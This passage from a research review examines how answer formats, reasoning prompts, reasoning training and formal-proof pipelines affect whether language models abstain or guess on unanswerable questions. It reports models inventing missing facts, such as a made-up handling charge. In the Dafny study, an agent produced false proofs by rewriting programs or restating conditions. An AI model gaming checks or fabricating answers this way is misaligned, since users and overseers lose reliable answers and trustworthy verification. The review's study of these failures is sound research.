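The size of the form also matters. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. With this form, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model with simpler forms. Haiku scored 80.7% when an equally detailed prompt let it reply in prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format.

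Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that were cut off before they finished. Fan's scoring uses the last number in a reply if it can't find the answer field, so an unfinished reply may be counted as wrong even though the model never gave an answer. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only through a function call, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10% because it wrote no reasoning before its answer.

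*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used causal inference to analyse GPT-4o's results and found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Overall, structured formats seem to do little harm to strong models on questions well within their ability. These accuracy figures don't show whether the weaker models lost points by guessing or by failing to answer.

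### When only one format can say "no answer"

Suppose a researcher compares a solver that can return "uncertain" with free text that must end in True or False. On unanswerable questions, the solver will look more honest, but the *PhantomFill* results show that a missing option alone can produce a gap of 100 points. On answerable questions, the solver may look less capable, since allowing the same option lowered free-text accuracy by 20 points in Ling and colleagues' experiment. The researcher could therefore make either format score higher by changing the mix of questions.

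Some of the comparisons described earlier have this problem. Ye and colleagues' solver could report that its formulas were ambiguous or contradictory, while their program pipeline normally had to print an answer or crash. The permitted outputs may therefore explain some of the difference in abstention, and giving the program a "cannot be determined" branch might have narrowed it. Olausson and colleagues allowed "Uncertain" in both free text and the prover pipeline, so their results are less open to this explanation.

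A researcher can't correct for a missing option afterwards, because its effect varies so much between models. Adding an escape value to the required form stopped GPT-5.5 from fabricating, changed nothing for most open models, and raised Haiku's fabrication rate from zero to 58%. The only reliable remedy is to rerun the experiment with the same options in both formats. Even then, Lee's results show that abstention can differ by almost 30 points if software enforces the options in only one format.

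## Studies of free-text reasoning: prompting, length and reasoning training

Telling a model to think step by step, giving it more room to think, and training it to reason at length have different effects on abstention. The instruction usually makes models abstain more, or changes little. Extra length rarely helps. Models trained to reason at length usually abstain less than the models they were built from, but this doesn't show that working in prose itself encourages guessing.

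### Telling a model to reason

The best results for reasoning come from Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions from *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). Each question has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining became correct. The set includes simple factual questions (Pop-QA), questions from school and professional exams (MMLU), and questions about the scales of Carnatic music, a South Indian tradition that models have little knowledge of.

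The table shows how a step-by-step instruction changed the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the six models. Each cell gives the percentage without the instruction, then with it. The last column is calculated from the published abstention rates.

| | Abstained when unanswerable | Correct when answerable | Abstained when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-QA | 83.6 / 95.8 | 91.2 / 89.6 | 8 / 9 |
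| MMLU | 26.0 / 39.4 | 77.0 / 80.8 | 2 / 4 |
| Carnatic music | 32.8 / 67.1 | 48.0 / 40.2 | 8 / 40 |

The instruction raised abstention recall for all six models on MMLU and the music questions. GPT-4 Turbo's extra caution did almost no harm on MMLU. With the instruction, it abstained on 40% of the answerable music questions, but most of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. Wrong answers to these questions fell from 44% to 20%, while correct answers fell by 8 points.

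These questions suit reasoning unusually well, because a model has to work out the right answer to see that it is missing from the options. A question that asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight is different, because the model can't work out the dose however long it reasons.

Saadat and colleagues, whose study supplied the homework problem about Paige, used questions that do lack information. They came from UMWP, a set of altered maths word problems that several other studies also use. The basic prompt asked for an option letter with no explanation, and told models to choose "I don't know" if information was missing. Adding step-by-step reasoning had these effects on overall accuracy, which counts correct answers and correct abstentions together:

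| | Letter only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.0% | 65.3% |

They also calculated an abstention score by multiplying the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained by its stated confidence, from 1 to 5. Reasoning raised this score for all four models. GPT-4o's rise, from 3.53 to 4.07, must have come mostly from higher stated confidence. Its accuracy was 97.7% on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so it must already have abstained on at least 95% of the unanswerable ones. The matching score for abstaining on answerable questions also rose for all four models, from 0.01 to 0.23 for GPT-4o. Reasoning may help models that fail to recognize unanswerable questions, but give models that already recognize them more chances to find fault with answerable ones.

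Neither study separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of encouraging a model to abstain as cleanly as Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Their questions concern images or long documents. They made about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of a picture, hiding a page or asking about something that isn't shown. Models could always say "I don't know", but half of the prompts added a strong warning about the consequences of wrong answers. These are the recall figures, in percent:

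| | Plain | Step by step | Plain, with warning | Step by step, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| Images: GPT-5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 37.2 | 39.8 |
| Images: Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 4.0 | 2.8 | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| Documents: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| Documents: GPT-5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Documents: Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 3.6 | 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.8 |

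The warning raised recall by 14 to 59 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by at most 7 points. The instruction to reason changed recall by at most 6 points in either direction. The comparison is weak for GPT-5, which reasons before it replies even without the instruction, but Claude and Qwen show the same pattern.

The subject of the model's reasoning seems to matter more. In another condition, Claude had to reason about whether the evidence was available before answering. On the image questions, its recall was 62.8%, against 1.6% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and it still answered 64.3% of the answerable questions correctly. It also had the highest correlation score of any single-model method in the study on images, at 0.334, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect decisions.

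The same prompt worked less well on documents. It raised recall to 82.8% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions to 46.4%, for a score of 0.284. Asking Claude for its confidence and keeping only its most confident answers scored 0.368, although the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the test questions.

*Answering the Wrong Question* found evidence for the opposite effect by adding a step-by-step prompt to five existing methods for deciding when a model should abstain, such as checking the probability it gave its answer or having models criticise each other. All five did worse on average across four models and nine datasets. The paper reports a mean loss of 2.6%, while its overall scores imply about 2.3 points.

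This effect is small. The score is the share of questions on which the method correctly abstained because the model would have been wrong, or correctly answered because it would have been right. Unlike abstention recall, this score falls with needless abstentions as well as guesses, so the loss doesn't show that the prompt led to more guessing. Two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b, also reason at length regardless of the prompt.

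### Letting it reason for longer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by stopping s1.1, an open reasoning model, after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of reasoning and making it give a final answer. With more tokens, it got more answerable questions right, but its abstention recall did not improve on school maths problems with their context deleted, and it got worse on UMWP. A reasoning version of Llama 70B, distilled from DeepSeek R1, showed the same trend. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they changed its "reasoning effort" setting. It's hard to say why, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how that setting works.

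*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Dynasor-CoT, a method that ends reasoning early and was designed to save computation on ordinary questions. It checks a model's provisional answers during reasoning and stops the model once they agree. On SUM, a set of competition-style maths problems altered to have no answer, the method raised the abstention rate of all five models by 12 to 35 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate rose from 21.1% to 56.3%, with well under half as many tokens. On answerable problems, stopping early lowered accuracy by up to 7 percentage points.

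Some of that gain has little to do with guessing. Without a cutoff, these models sometimes reason until they run out of tokens and never answer. Stopping them earlier can turn such a failure into an "I don't know", which is better for the user but doesn't show that a longer trace would have ended in a guess.

More rounds of checking don't reliably help either. In the image and document tests, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste also had one copy of a model answer and a second copy either approve the answer or replace it with "I don't know". In a longer version, the second copy could also send the answer back for revision. Allowing GPT-5 up to three rounds of revision made it more willing to answer in general. On the image questions, recall fell from 61.7% to 45.8%, while correct answers to answerable questions rose from 53.6% to 59.1%.

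Reasoning models also write more when a question has no answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems, so that the problems no longer had a unique answer. DeepSeek R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

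The missing number could cause both the long search and the guess, since a model that can't find a solution will keep looking. The length therefore may not have caused the bad answer. The interruption experiments are better evidence of whether length has an effect, because they change the length without changing the question.

People seem to handle unanswerable questions differently from reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, a September 2026 study, analysed responses from 83 people who judged whether questions were answerable and then either answered them or explained what was missing. They took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their traces, so much of what followed may have been unnecessary. The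 study proposes a training reward for stopping sooner.

### Training a model to reason

The strongest evidence that reasoning reduces abstention comes from comparing models before and after reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were made from: s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The reasoning versions' abstention recall was 24% lower on average. Recall also fell on maths and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help most and where the same models had become more accurate on answerable questions. In a typical failure, the model made up the missing fact and then calculated with it.

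Fan and colleagues' results on the school problems with a missing number show the same difference, with one notable exception. The lengths are average tokens per reply:

| | Length, complete problem | Length, missing number | Abstained, missing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not trained to reason* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
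| Gemma 2 27B | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | 216 | 210 | 47.8% |
| *Trained to reason* | | | |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

Most of these models differ in many ways besides reasoning training, but s1.1 is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with reasoning training added, so the two can be compared directly. The abstention rate fell from 44% before training to 16% after, but the size of the drop depends on the questions. On competition problems with a missing premise, both models abstained 15.4% of the time. When Fan and colleagues attached an unrelated question to each story, so that a problem about cookies ended by asking about pencils, Qwen abstained 98.3% of the time and s1.1 only 57.0%.

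OpenAI's o1 is the exception. It had the highest abstention rate in the table and abstained on 99% of the cookie-and-pencil questions. So training a model to reason doesn't have to make it worse at abstaining, and how developers do the training must matter.

One possible cause is the reward. Verifiable-reward training is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model based on an automatic check of its final answer. If "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing is the better strategy, as it is on most tests. Kirichenko and colleagues isolated this stage using Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention recall mostly rose during the earlier stages, in which the models imitated good replies and learned which replies people prefer, then fell after the verifiable-reward stage. For questions with missing context, however, the sharp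 drop came earlier, during imitation, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions.

The reward can't be the direct cause in s1.1 or the distilled DeepSeek models. They learned by copying long solutions written by other reasoning models and were not themselves rewarded for answers. If those solutions nearly always end in an answer, a model that copies them will learn to end in one too.

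The September 2026 study repeated the comparison with reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its prompt warned that information might be missing and told models to abstain if so. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds, and estimated how much reasoning training widened the gap between answering and abstaining:

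[logit(A) − logit(U)] for reasoning models − [logit(A) − logit(U)] for instruction-tuned models = 1.67

Here A is the chance of answering an answerable question correctly, U is the chance of abstaining on an unanswerable one, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The estimate of 1.67 (95% credible interval 1.54 to 1.80) means that the ratio of the odds of a correct answer to the odds of a correct abstention was about 5.3 times as high after reasoning training.

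That is a large difference, but it could arise without any loss of abstention. Suppose an instruction-tuned model answers 70% of answerable questions correctly and abstains on 70% of unanswerable ones. If training raised its accuracy on answerable questions to 92.5% and left its abstention rate unchanged, the estimate would also be 1.67. The study concludes that abstention itself deteriorated, which fits the other results, but this estimate alone doesn't establish that.

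The instruction-tuned models also did better at abstaining than at answering in four of the six families. The two versions of a model in each pair may differ in more than their reasoning training.

### Worse judgement, or a lower bar for answering?

Recall alone can't show whether a model has become worse at spotting unanswerable questions or just more likely to answer any question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also reports precision, so readers can check which happened.

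Their questions are the kind a person might ask a household robot. Someone asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, but the robot has never been in the bathroom, or asks about "the pillow" in a house with several. The model sees video of the rooms and has to answer or abstain. Half of the 3,272 questions call for abstention. The table compares the ordinary "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images, with the "Thinking" version, in percent:

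| | Recall: Instruct | Recall: Thinking | Precision: Instruct | Precision: Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.59 | 25.55 | 66.55 | 74.78 |
| 4B | 27.93 | 27.08 | 80.74 | 81.73 |
| 8B | 33.92 | 27.02 | 81.98 | 83.71 |
| 32B | 31.30 | 21.70 | 87.52 | 91.73 |

People scored 91% on recall, so all of these versions perform poorly at the task. At the largest size, the Thinking version missed more of the unanswerable questions than the Instruct version did. But its abstentions were more often justified, and the two figures together imply that it abstained on only 2.0% of answerable questions, compared with 4.5% for the Instruct version. The odds of abstaining were about 10 times higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones for the Instruct version, and about 14 times higher for the Thinking version. By that measure, the Thinking version was at least as good at telling the questions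 apart, but it had a higher threshold for abstaining.

If reasoning training mostly lowers a model's threshold for answering, the model may still be able to detect gaps, and a change of prompt or reward could get it to use that ability. Developers would have to teach the ability again if training had destroyed it.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning traces suggest that much of the ability survives. Kirichenko and colleagues had their judge read the traces as well as the final replies, and found more expressions of doubt in the traces. The models often wrote that something was missing and then gave a definite answer. However, counting doubt in the trace as abstention would overstate the ability, because it lowered precision, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself about everything.

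Liu and colleagues examined the failures more closely, using five open reasoning models. Their prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know" and told models not to add assumptions. They sorted replies to 1,000 altered maths problems into three outcomes:

- **Correct abstention:** the model says that the problem can't be solved as stated.
- **Invented answer:** the model supplies the missing detail itself. In one case it added a $9.99 handling charge to a question about the price of an appliance.
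- **Endless reasoning:** the model goes round in circles until it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after noting that the problem lacks information.

The five models' abstention rates ranged from 16.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. The remaining cases included guesses and runs that ended without an answer because the model never finished. A study that reports only abstention rates counts both as the same failure.

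To test whether the models could recognize that the questions were unanswerable, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the endless attempts, the model abstained correctly at one of these points. It also did so in a notable share of the attempts that ended in an invented answer, and this share was higher for larger models. At each point they also asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable, and a high percentage of the explanations were correct.

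I would not put much weight on those explanations — the request gives the game away.

If the request tells a model that a question has no answer, the model can look for the flaw even if it would never have suspected one otherwise. Interrupting an attempt dozens of times also gives the model dozens of chances to say "I don't know", and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the same treatment led to abstention on answerable questions.

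Their other test avoids both problems. They trained probes, which are linear classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones while the model was working on them. The probes' accuracy rose steadily during the reasoning, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time. So on these questions, longer reasoning made the two kinds easier to tell apart from the model's internal activity, even when the final answer didn't reflect the difference.

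The probes may be detecting odd wording rather than the flaws themselves, because the unanswerable problems are edited copies. Even so, the signal is useful for deciding when to abstain. Liu and colleagues monitored it during reasoning and encouraged the model to abstain when it indicated a flawed question. Abstention rates on SUM rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

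*Answering the Wrong Question* gets at the same information from outside, without access to a model's internal activity. Its method, Trace Inversion, has three steps:

1. The model reasons about the question as usual.
2. Given only the reasoning, a model reconstructs the question that it seems to answer.
3. The system compares the reconstruction with the original, and abstains if they differ too much.

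If a model has filled a gap with an invented number, the number should appear in the reconstructed question. Some differences are subtler. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The reconstruction asked who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which invites a stereotype instead of asking for a fact. A comparison based on overall similarity of wording missed the change, but a model trained to check whether one text supports another caught it. Combining three such comparisons, the method beat the five existing methods in 33 of 36 tests. A written trace can therefore help a system abstain even when the model that wrote it guessed.

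### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. The studies in which step-by-step prompts helped most used GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and 2024, and compared reasoning with a bare answer. Those models could work through a question only when the prompt told them to. The studies in which reasoning hurt mostly compared models with different training, all of which were free to write out their work. Both kinds of comparison have been made on UMWP, where GPT-4 handled the questions better when told to reason, and reasoning-trained models handled them worse than the models they came from.

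Whether the prompt permits abstaining explains some of the remaining differences in results. Abstain-QA lists "I don't know" among the options, whereas many AbstentionBench questions include no hint that abstaining is allowed. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when a model should abstain, recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. But in Wu and colleagues' robot questions, a similar prompt raised the recall of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28.6% to 75.9% and lowered its precision from 76.9% to 56.8%, not far above the 50% that abstaining at random would give.

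Permission to abstain can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues' study and the September 2026 study both explicitly allowed models to abstain, and the reasoning models still abstained too little.

Abstention also depends on how obvious it is that a question can't be answered. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 78.5% of image questions reworded to ask for something unavailable, but on only 26.2% of those where part of the picture was masked. In documents, it abstained on 86.4% of questions whose evidence had been removed and 37.6% of those where a false caption contradicted the evidence. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain when a question is obviously unanswerable and try to recover an answer when some evidence remains. A test made mostly of obviously unanswerable questions will overstate how often models abstain when some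 evidence remains.

Most of these results are for models that are no longer current. The newest commercial models compared, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the September 2026 study used only open models of modest size. Results for newer models come from experiments that didn't vary reasoning. GPT-5.5 answered "uncertain" too often in Chen and colleagues' logic puzzles, and it fabricated reactions in only 2% of its prose replies in Usman's test. These results suggest that reasoning training doesn't always lead to guessing, but a proper test would need a version of GPT-5.5 without that training, which OpenAI hasn't released.

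## Evidence from systems that must prove an answer or decline

A model can notice a gap and still answer. Some systems therefore don't let the model decide whether to answer. They return an answer only if a separate check accepts a proof of it, or at least a step-by-step argument for it, and otherwise return nothing.

Almost all tests of these systems use questions with definite answers, so the tests can show whether declining prevents mistakes, but not whether a system recognizes a question that nobody could answer.

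### From a question to a checked proof

Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, describe a complete pipeline for competition maths, in which Lean makes the final check:

1. A model reasons in prose and commits to an answer.
2. A second model, the formaliser, turns the question and that answer into a Lean theorem.
3. Lean checks that the theorem is well formed, and a judge model checks that it matches the question. If either check fails, the formaliser tries again.
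4. Another model writes a proof, using the prose reasoning as a plan.
5. Lean checks the proof. Extra software rejects any proof that alters the theorem, adds an axiom or leaves a step unproved.
6. If the proof fails, a judge model decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. Wrong mathematics goes back to step 1, and wrong code to step 4. When the permitted attempts run out, the pipeline returns no answer.

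In one problem, the model first derived π⁷ instead of the correct π⁶, then redid the derivation because the proof failed.

Most failures along this route end in no answer. The dangerous failure is at step 3, where the pipeline can accept a theorem that doesn't match the question and Lean can then certify a wrong answer. Leang and colleagues measured this on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 by removing the judge and accepting the first well-formed theorem. Their percentages imply that the pipeline certified 19 answers with the judge, all correct, and 11 without it, five of them wrong.

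How often the pipeline abstains also depends on how many attempts the developer allows. With an open formaliser called Goedel, six tries at writing the theorem were enough for about 68% of the 30 problems, while covering all of them took about 120 tries. A developer who stopped at six would get no answer to about a third of the problems, even though the pipeline could eventually prove an answer to every one.

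The judge at step 3 is still a language model. *Beyond the Library* (2026) adds a second check, in which one model translates the Lean code back into English without seeing the original and another compares that translation with the original. Its formaliser can also report that it can't express a statement faithfully, and why. Such checks can still miss errors. *M2F* (2026) reports an error in a benchmark problem that GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models missed when they compared meanings. The error was found only when work on a formal proof exposed an inconsistency.

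An unanswerable question would cause a different difficulty. If a model answered 11 to the problem about Paige's homework, a faithful theorem would look like this:

```lean
theorem paige_has_eleven (maths science : Nat)
    (h1 : maths + science = 44)
    (h2 : maths ≤ 43) (h3 : science ≤ 12) :
    43 - maths = 11 := by
  omega
```

Lean correctly rejects this because Paige might have finished all 43 maths problems. But the pipeline gets the same result, a failed proof, when a theorem is true and the model can't prove it. To justify "cannot be determined", the pipeline would have to prove that two different answers fit the facts, and MAGENTA has no step for that.

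### Why a failed proof doesn't make an answer wrong

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, counted where the proofs fail. They took 378 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and had a 7-billion-parameter model solve each one 32 times. They grouped answers that mean the same thing, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and tried to prove up to four of the most common answers to each problem in Lean. This is what happened to the 1,403 answers:

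| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No usable Lean statement | 741 | 52.8% |
| Lean statement with errors | 251 | 17.9% |
| Valid statement, no proof found | 271 | 19.3% |
| Proved | 140 | 10.0% |

About 71% of the answers failed before the search for a proof began. These construction failures are weak evidence about whether the answer is right. For example, one problem was to find the product of four cosines. The model gave the correct answer, 1/16, in 84% of its attempts, but the formaliser couldn't write a valid statement of it.

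A successful proof can also mislead. Another problem asks for the side length of an equilateral triangle inside a parabola, which is 16√3. The formaliser again produced no valid statement for the correct answer. One of the 32 attempts gave 16, and for that answer the formaliser wrote the theorem "16 = 16", which Lean proved. A pipeline that returned whichever answer had a proof would have returned 16.

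Bourigault and colleagues checked 45 examples by hand and estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements captured the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one proved statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. The estimate is rough because one person did the checking, but it is far below the 74% that an automatic test had rated true and non-trivial.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results that AI systems produce, labels a claim "refuted" only if there is a counterexample or a proof of its negation. It labels other failures, including a failed proof, "inconclusive" or "error".

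### The coverage cliff

Bourigault and colleagues found that a proof is much more trustworthy when most of the model's attempts agree with it. They define proved coverage as the share of the 32 attempts whose answers Lean proved, not the share of questions answered. The last column gives the accuracy of the most common proved answer:

| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with a proof | Proved answer correct |
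|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 283 | 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

They call the drop from 96% to 20% a coverage cliff. The 20% comes from only ten problems, two of which had a correct proved answer, so it is very uncertain. It's also unclear how much of the drop is due to Lean. When proved coverage is low, any proved answer is one the model rarely gave, and rare answers are usually wrong with or without a proof.

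Their remedy is a rule for when to trust a proof. It sets minimum values for proved coverage, for the share of attempts that reached a valid statement, and for a margin:

margin = share of attempts giving the proved answer − share giving the most common unproved answer

For the triangle, the margin is 1/32 − 28/32, or −0.84, so the rule rejects the proof of 16.

The minimum values have to pass a statistical test before the pipeline may use them. Suppose that on problems with known answers, a rule accepts *m* answers and *k* of them are wrong. The test finds the error rate U at which so few mistakes would be just barely plausible:

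P(Binomial(*m*, U) ≤ *k*) = δ

Bourigault and colleagues set δ, the accepted chance that the test is misleading, at 5%. The pipeline may use the rule only if U is at most 15%; otherwise it abstains on every problem.

In one run, the most permissive rule accepted 35 answers, one of which was wrong. If the researchers had chosen that rule in advance, U would have been about 13% and the rule would have passed. But they chose among 125 rules using the same data, and one could have looked good by luck. Correcting for this by dividing δ by 125 raises U for the same 35 answers to 25.7%, so the pipeline abstained on everything.

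Across 20 random divisions of the data, the strict version never found an acceptable rule, while a version that picked its rule on separate data found one 12 times. Replacing the formaliser with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model specialized in Lean, raised the share of problems with at least one proof from 28% to 79%. The strict version then found an acceptable rule 17 times out of 20, and the pipeline answered about 48% of problems with 98% accuracy. A larger formaliser from the same family did slightly worse.

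This is a sound way to decide when to abstain, and withholding every answer is appropriate when the evidence is thin. But Lean seems to have added little on these problems. Simply withholding answers when the prose attempts disagreed gave 97% accuracy on the 89% of problems that were answered.

### When declining is really a breakdown

Other systems also accept or decline an answer, but without a formal proof. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) rewrites a prose solution as a list of small steps. Each step must justify every change from the previous one by citing a known result, doing a calculation or pointing to a fact in the problem. Language models judge each step separately, and the system declines if any objection remains after a limited number of repairs.

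Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran Theoria on small open models and recorded why it returned no answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and "mixed" means Qwen3-14B with gpt-oss-20b doing the rewriting:

| | Attempts | Certified | Declined | Execution error | Certified answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, mixed | 300 | 105 | 83 | 112 | 87.6% |
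| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 300 | 136 | 61 | 103 | 72.8% |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 300 | 24 | 241 | 35 | 75.0% |
| AIME 2025, mixed | 90 | 19 | 2 | 69 | 94.7% |

On AIME, 18 of the system's 19 certified answers were right, compared with 49% of the model's first attempts. This accuracy alone overstates how careful the system was, because it declined only twice. The other 69 attempts ended in execution errors, including 65 where the software stalled.

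Even the recorded declines were mostly breakdowns, judging by a separate run on 100 problems with Qwen3-14B in every role. Twelve problems ended in execution errors. Of the 88 that finished, 60 ended because the model couldn't produce a valid list of steps, and 67 never reached a judge. A common mistake, made in 117 of 277 responses, was to put the label of a fact in the space meant for the answer.

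Changing only the model that rewrote the solutions, from Qwen3-14B to gpt-oss-20b, raised coverage on GPQA from 14.5% to 30.0%. Accuracy was 81.0% before the change and 90.0% after, so the weaker model's extra abstentions brought no visible gain in accuracy.

Breakdowns can still be useful if they happen more often on questions the model would get wrong. Gupta and colleagues compared Theoria's mixed version with a simple alternative that used about as many output tokens. The alternative asked Qwen3-14B each question eight times in prose and answered only if all eight attempts agreed. Both methods answered 35% of GPQA questions. Theoria got 87.6% of its answers right and the prose method got 82.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

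Theoria can also get a rejected step accepted by adding an assumption, which it records as a standard convention of the field. Answers certified without added assumptions were right 96.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for answers that needed them. The two groups contain different questions, so the assumptions may not have caused the errors. But an added assumption can introduce a guess into an otherwise valid argument, so a developer who wanted fewer guesses could have the system decline these cases too.

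With stronger models, breakdowns are less of a problem and the comparison is more informative. Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They also had Claude Opus judge each solution as a whole, with instructions to abstain if uncertain:

| | Certified | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 9 | 80 |
| Claude Opus judging the whole solution | 148 | 134 | 14 | 37 |

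Theoria declined more than twice as often as the whole-solution judge, but its certified answers were hardly more accurate (91.4% against 90.5%). It made five fewer mistakes and gave 38 fewer correct answers, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 7.6 times the credit for a correct one. When the researchers ranked the solutions by the judge's confidence and kept the top 105, the same number Theoria certified, 97 were correct. The structured format seems mainly to have made the threshold for answering stricter.

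Checking step by step did help with one kind of error. Saldivar and Slivinski planted mistakes in 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5 look for them, both step by step and by judging each proof as a whole. Checking step by step caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, while judging the whole proof caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. A prose solution to Paige's problem that assumed, without saying so, that she had finished her science would contain a hidden assumption, so this is some evidence that a stricter format can expose guesses that are easy to miss in prose.

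### Proving a different claim

A model that has to produce a proof can also change what it is proving. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested this on 206 short Python programs, half correct and half with bugs, each paired with a condition that its output should meet.

Lahiri's pipeline uses Dafny, a programming language whose software checks proofs about programs. The model first writes down what the documentation implies about the permitted inputs and any library functions, before it sees the condition to prove. It then translates the program line by line. Software freezes all of this, so the model can add only proof steps afterwards. The pipeline rejects a program only if it can prove that the program breaks the condition on a particular input. If it can prove neither this nor that the program is correct, it gives no verdict.

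Lahiri compared this pipeline with GPT-5.6 Sol judging the programs directly, and with an agent that could use Dafny however it liked. The counts for the unrestricted agent follow from rounded percentages:

| | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged pipeline | 118 | 10 | 78 | 92% |
| Model as judge | 148 | 58 | 0 | 72% |
| Unrestricted agent with Dafny | about 101 | about 101 | about 4 | 50% |

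The unrestricted agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the false proofs it had rewritten the program, in 35% it had restated the condition using functions it invented, and in 8% it had openly assumed something it needed to prove. Dafny checked every proof correctly, but the agent had a reason to find a proof and could choose what to prove, so a formal checker alone did not stop it from guessing.

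The staged pipeline scores higher than the judge once the penalty for a wrong verdict exceeds about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. That threshold is much lower than Theoria's, but the comparison with the judge unfairly favors the pipeline. Lahiri asked the judge only whether each program met its condition, and it gave a verdict every time. With an explicit option to abstain, it might have withheld some of its 58 wrong verdicts.

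The staged pipeline's own mistakes came mostly from assumptions about inputs. In two cases the translation accepted only whole numbers, so the model could prove that a program worked even though it failed on decimals. In another case, the model had to define Python's `max` function and copied the program's bug into the definition, and the freeze then kept the error in place.

The results also depend heavily on the model. In the same pipeline, GPT-5 mini issued 38 false proofs that buggy programs were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued only two, but it had few chances to make this mistake, because in 349 of its 412 runs its translation failed a check before any attempt at a proof. Each program had two runs, one to prove it correct and one to prove it faulty.

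### Rules for policies and permissions

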